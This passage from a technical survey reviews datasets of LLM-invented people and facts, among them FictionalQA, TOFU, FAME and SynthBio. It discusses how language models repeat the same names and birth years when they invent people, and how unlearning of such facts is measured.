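Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models learned mainly general patterns of the fiction rather than individual facts. They checked whether shared words or names could explain which withheld questions the model learned to answer correctly, and found no unusual overlap. But they suspect that the documents overlap across events and styles more than they wanted, and they report many duplicate questions. After they removed the exact duplicates, two differently worded questions about one event still had the same answer, "Lake Ypsilon".

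The claims about the dataset have become more modest. The abstract published under the earlier title, *A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying Memorization and Knowledge Acquisition*, describes such data as effective in "teasing apart" forms of memorisation, while the revised abstract calls it useful for studying them.

FictionalQA is about events, and its people have no fixed list of attributes, so its scores can't be compared with those on bioS. It is still relevant to biographies, because the difficulty comes from having one language model invent both the training material and the withheld material, and because many of the questions ask for a person's name. One asks which entrepreneur was responsible for some ice cream carts, and the options include Lila Sorvino, Dr. Lila Harrington and Lillian Abbott. The wrong options were answers to other questions, so GPT-4o had evidently used similar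 names more than once.

### The same few people

In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) measured how often a language model repeats the same details when it invents people. They asked a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 1,000 times for a random sketch of a fictional, notable person. Of the people it invented, 966 were women, 764 were born in 1985, 572 were born in Paris or Tokyo, and 284 had the first name Evelyn.

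In a corpus like this, a model that always answered "1985" would get 76% of birth years right. Repeated names could also make a question such as "Where was Evelyn Nightingale born?" ambiguous. The surname Nightingale occurred 117 times, so if surnames were independent of first names, about 33 of the 1,000 people would be called Evelyn Nightingale.

That was an early chat model, but newer ones have the same problem. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, with simple prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The name Elias was in 26.5% of them, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. The word "keeper", usually of a lighthouse, was in 48.1%. Elara was also the third most common first name in the Llama 2 biographies.

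These names are not common in the models' training data. Elias occurs about 900 times as often in the generated stories as in a collection of contemporary novels. For the one model with public training data, Hamilton and Mimno found that only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in the later stages of training contain any of the 11 words. They suspect that those stages steer models towards safe material, but have not tested this. All four models favour much the same words, so an experimenter can't expect much more variety from using several generators.

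There is less evidence on professions in invented profiles. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), all ten people that GPT-4o invented had white-collar jobs in technology, business or management. Ten is a very small sample, though the Llama 2 biographies were also skewed, with 211 astronauts in 1,000.

Asking for more original names does not stop models from reusing the same ones. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested 20 models and model variants on 44,782 stories in four languages. On average, a model's most common name accounted for 21% to 23% of its characters, whether or not the prompt told it to avoid clichés. Letting the model reason before it answered did not reduce the repetition either.

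Forbidding each model's 20 most common names reduced the share of the top name to 8%, but other names became common instead. Google's Gemma, for example, used Hemlock 44 times. The names also became stranger. In English stories, the share of characters whose first name appears in US birth records fell from 52.2% to 20.2%.

Keeping a running count of names across the whole corpus worked better. The model writes a story with placeholders and proposes several sets of names, and a program avoids sets with names that are already too common. The chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, or to 1.0% when only first names count. The chance that two people in bioS share a first name is 0.25%.

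### Drawing the facts from outside

The running count controls only names. A more thorough remedy is to take the choice of facts away from the language model.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to create *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a set of questions and answers about invented authors. In a trial with 50 authors, they used a simple prompt that let GPT-4 choose the details. Most of the authors were born in the 1970s, very often in 1975, and most of their book titles contained words like "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". For the final 200 authors, they therefore specified in the prompt each author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' occupations, along with words from real book titles. GPT-4 still made up the name, the awards and much of the rest.

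TOFU is more varied than the trial set, but its attributes are not independent. Each author's name was supposed to suit the author's birthplace, gender and year of birth, so a model could guess the country or gender from the name, as in the experiment that tied birthplaces to surnames.

*FAME* goes further by giving the language model a value for every topic. To measure the effect, it generated 50 people per language with and without these values. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose freely, between 42% (German) and 82% (Spanish) of the names were distinct. When the Faker program supplied the names, all of them were distinct in every language. For hobbies and interests, the proportion of distinct values rose from 32–58% to 86–91%.

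Choosing birthplaces from a list made them less varied in English. The proportion of distinct birthplaces fell from 56% to 48%, because the list contained only British cities, while the unconstrained model also used cities in the United States, Canada and Australia. Limiting the cities to one country per language also means that a person's name suggests their country of birth. But once a program chooses all the facts, the corpus counts as a rewritten one, because the language model no longer invents any of them.

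It is also possible to change the language model itself. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 to spread its probability over many valid answers. The training reduces

L = −Σ p*(y) log p(y),

where the sum runs over a set of acceptable answers y, p*(y) is the probability that the experimenter wants each to have, and p(y) is the probability that the model gives it. They trained one version on six unrelated tasks, such as naming a random fruit or date, and another on 210 sets of personal attributes drawn up by a program. The table gives the count of the most common value among 1,000 new biographies.

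| Attribute | Original model | Trained on unrelated tasks | Trained on personal attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 284 | 32 | 14 |
| Gender | 966 | 762 | 487 |
| Birth year | 764 | 211 | 39 |
| Birthplace | 305 | 35 | 16 |
| Career | 211 | 96 | 140 |

Practice at random choices carries over to biographies, but 21% of the people were still born in 1985. The second version fixed this because its training examples had roughly balanced birth years, genders and birthplaces. Careers remained uneven, with 140 architects. An experimenter who can draw up such examples can also draw the attributes for the corpus directly, which is simpler and gives exact probabilities.

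### What human editors can repair

Before any of this work, Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues had people correct what a language model invented for *SynthBio* (2021). They wanted to test programs that turn lists of attributes into prose, not to study how models store facts. A program chose each person's occupation, nationality, gender and birth date. A language model with 137 billion parameters then supplied the name, birthplace, family and other details, and human editors revised the list. The model wrote three biographies from each revised list, and editors revised those too.

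The editors judged only 2.3% of the attribute lists unsalvageable, but 43% of the biographies. This model was therefore much better at inventing a plausible person than at writing prose that kept to the list. Editing also cut the average biography from 234 words to 112, partly because the editors deleted statements that the list did not support. A current model would almost certainly do better, so the 43% is a poor guide to how much an experimenter would have to discard today.

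SynthBio's biographies kept to their attribute lists more closely than a comparable set of real biographies collected from Wikipedia. On a four-point scale of faithfulness to those lists, SynthBio averaged 3.75 and the Wikipedia set averaged 2.5.

Editors work on one person at a time, so they can miss faults that show up only across the whole corpus. Yuan and colleagues found that 5.1% of their invented people had a PhD, compared with about 2% of the US population, and that Western institutions were overrepresented. Editors also missed errors in single biographies. One invented person, Seung Ki Ahn, has Korean nationality but serves in the US military. Some pronouns did not match the person's gender, although the instructions told editors to check them.

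Editing time is another obstacle. Editors spent an average of 154 seconds on each attribute list and 239 seconds on each biography, and about 670 hours in total to produce a final set of 2,249 people. At that rate, a corpus of 100,000 people, the number in bioS, would take about 30,000 hours.

### Removing facts from a model

Unlike the other corpora, TOFU is meant to test unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models, and researchers still use it, for instance in *ICCU* (2026).

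Maini and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, on 20 questions and answers about each of the 200 authors. They then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and remember the rest. For comparison, they trained a model on only the remaining authors.

Simple scores are misleading here. One measure, ROUGE, gives the share of the correct answer's words that the model reproduces in order. Before training, Llama-2-7B already scored 0.36 and Phi-1.5 scored 0.44, though neither had any information about these people. They could do this because the answers repeat much of the question. For example, one correct answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that gave the same sentence with "Romance" at the end would get eight of the ten words right.

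The researchers therefore also compare the probabilities of right and wrong answers. For a question q, let ã be a rewording of the correct answer and let â stand for each of five wrong answers in a similar form. The truth ratio is

R = [(1/5) Σ P(â | q)^(1/|â|)] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|),

where |a| is the number of tokens in an answer a. The exponents keep longer answers from being penalised for their length. A low ratio means that the model favours the correct answer even in words it was not trained on. But a model that never learned about Montenegro might also find one genre likelier than another. To allow for this, a statistical test compares the ratios of the model after unlearning with those of the reference model. If the test can easily tell them apart, the unlearning has failed.

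None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried in 2024 worked well. When a model had to forget two authors, the test could always distinguish it from the reference model. When models had to forget more authors, some passed the test, but they had lost so much ability that they were useless.

When Llama-2-7B was made to forget ten invented authors, one method sharply reduced its accuracy on the other invented authors, reduced it less on real authors and hardly affected its general knowledge. Maini and colleagues take this as a sign that related knowledge is entangled in the model. They may be right, but the questions and answers about the invented authors also share a style, so the method may have damaged the model's ability to answer in that style rather than the stored facts.

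Later results from FAME show that an answer can disappear while traces of the training remain. A reference model of 3 billion parameters, trained without the people to be forgotten, scored 29.2 on questions about them using BLEU, another measure of word overlap. This is again the score for getting the phrasing right and the facts wrong, as when a reference model answered a question about Monica Hughes with a complete sentence but the wrong date of birth. The model trained on everyone scored 49.2, and a method that trains it to say it does not know lowered this to 32.4. But a test for whether particular people had been in the training data still scored 0.868, compared with 0.507 for the reference model, a score close to chance.

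Datasets of model-invented people, such as TOFU, are useful for studying storage mainly because they come with two matched models, one trained on certain people and one not. The second model is used to measure how often facts about those people can be guessed, which would otherwise be unknown. However, TOFU can't show whether a model extracts facts from biographies, because the model trains on the same questions that the test uses.

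### Realistic documents in ordinary training text

The main advantage of an invented-fact corpus is that its news reports and blog posts resemble the web pages in a model's training data more closely than templated biographies do. In the FictionalQA experiments, adding 5% fiction left the models' ability to predict ordinary web text largely intact.

The documents can also contain knowledge that bioS leaves out, because a fact sheet gives reasons for events and relations between people. Questions can therefore go beyond a person's birth city or employer, though Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly kept to short factual answers because these are easier to score. They also published their prompts and code, so other researchers can generate a fresh set if the first one ends up in the training data of new models.

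It is not yet clear how well the approach works at full scale. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that in pretraining on a trillion tokens, the share of fiction could fall from 5% to 0.0005% or less, and nobody knows whether a corpus of this size would have a measurable effect at that share.

A language model can write in the realistic styles without choosing the facts. A program could draw the names, dates and places, as it does for FAME, and the language model could turn them into news articles and social media posts. The experimenter would still have to check the documents, but would know the guessing rate from the start.
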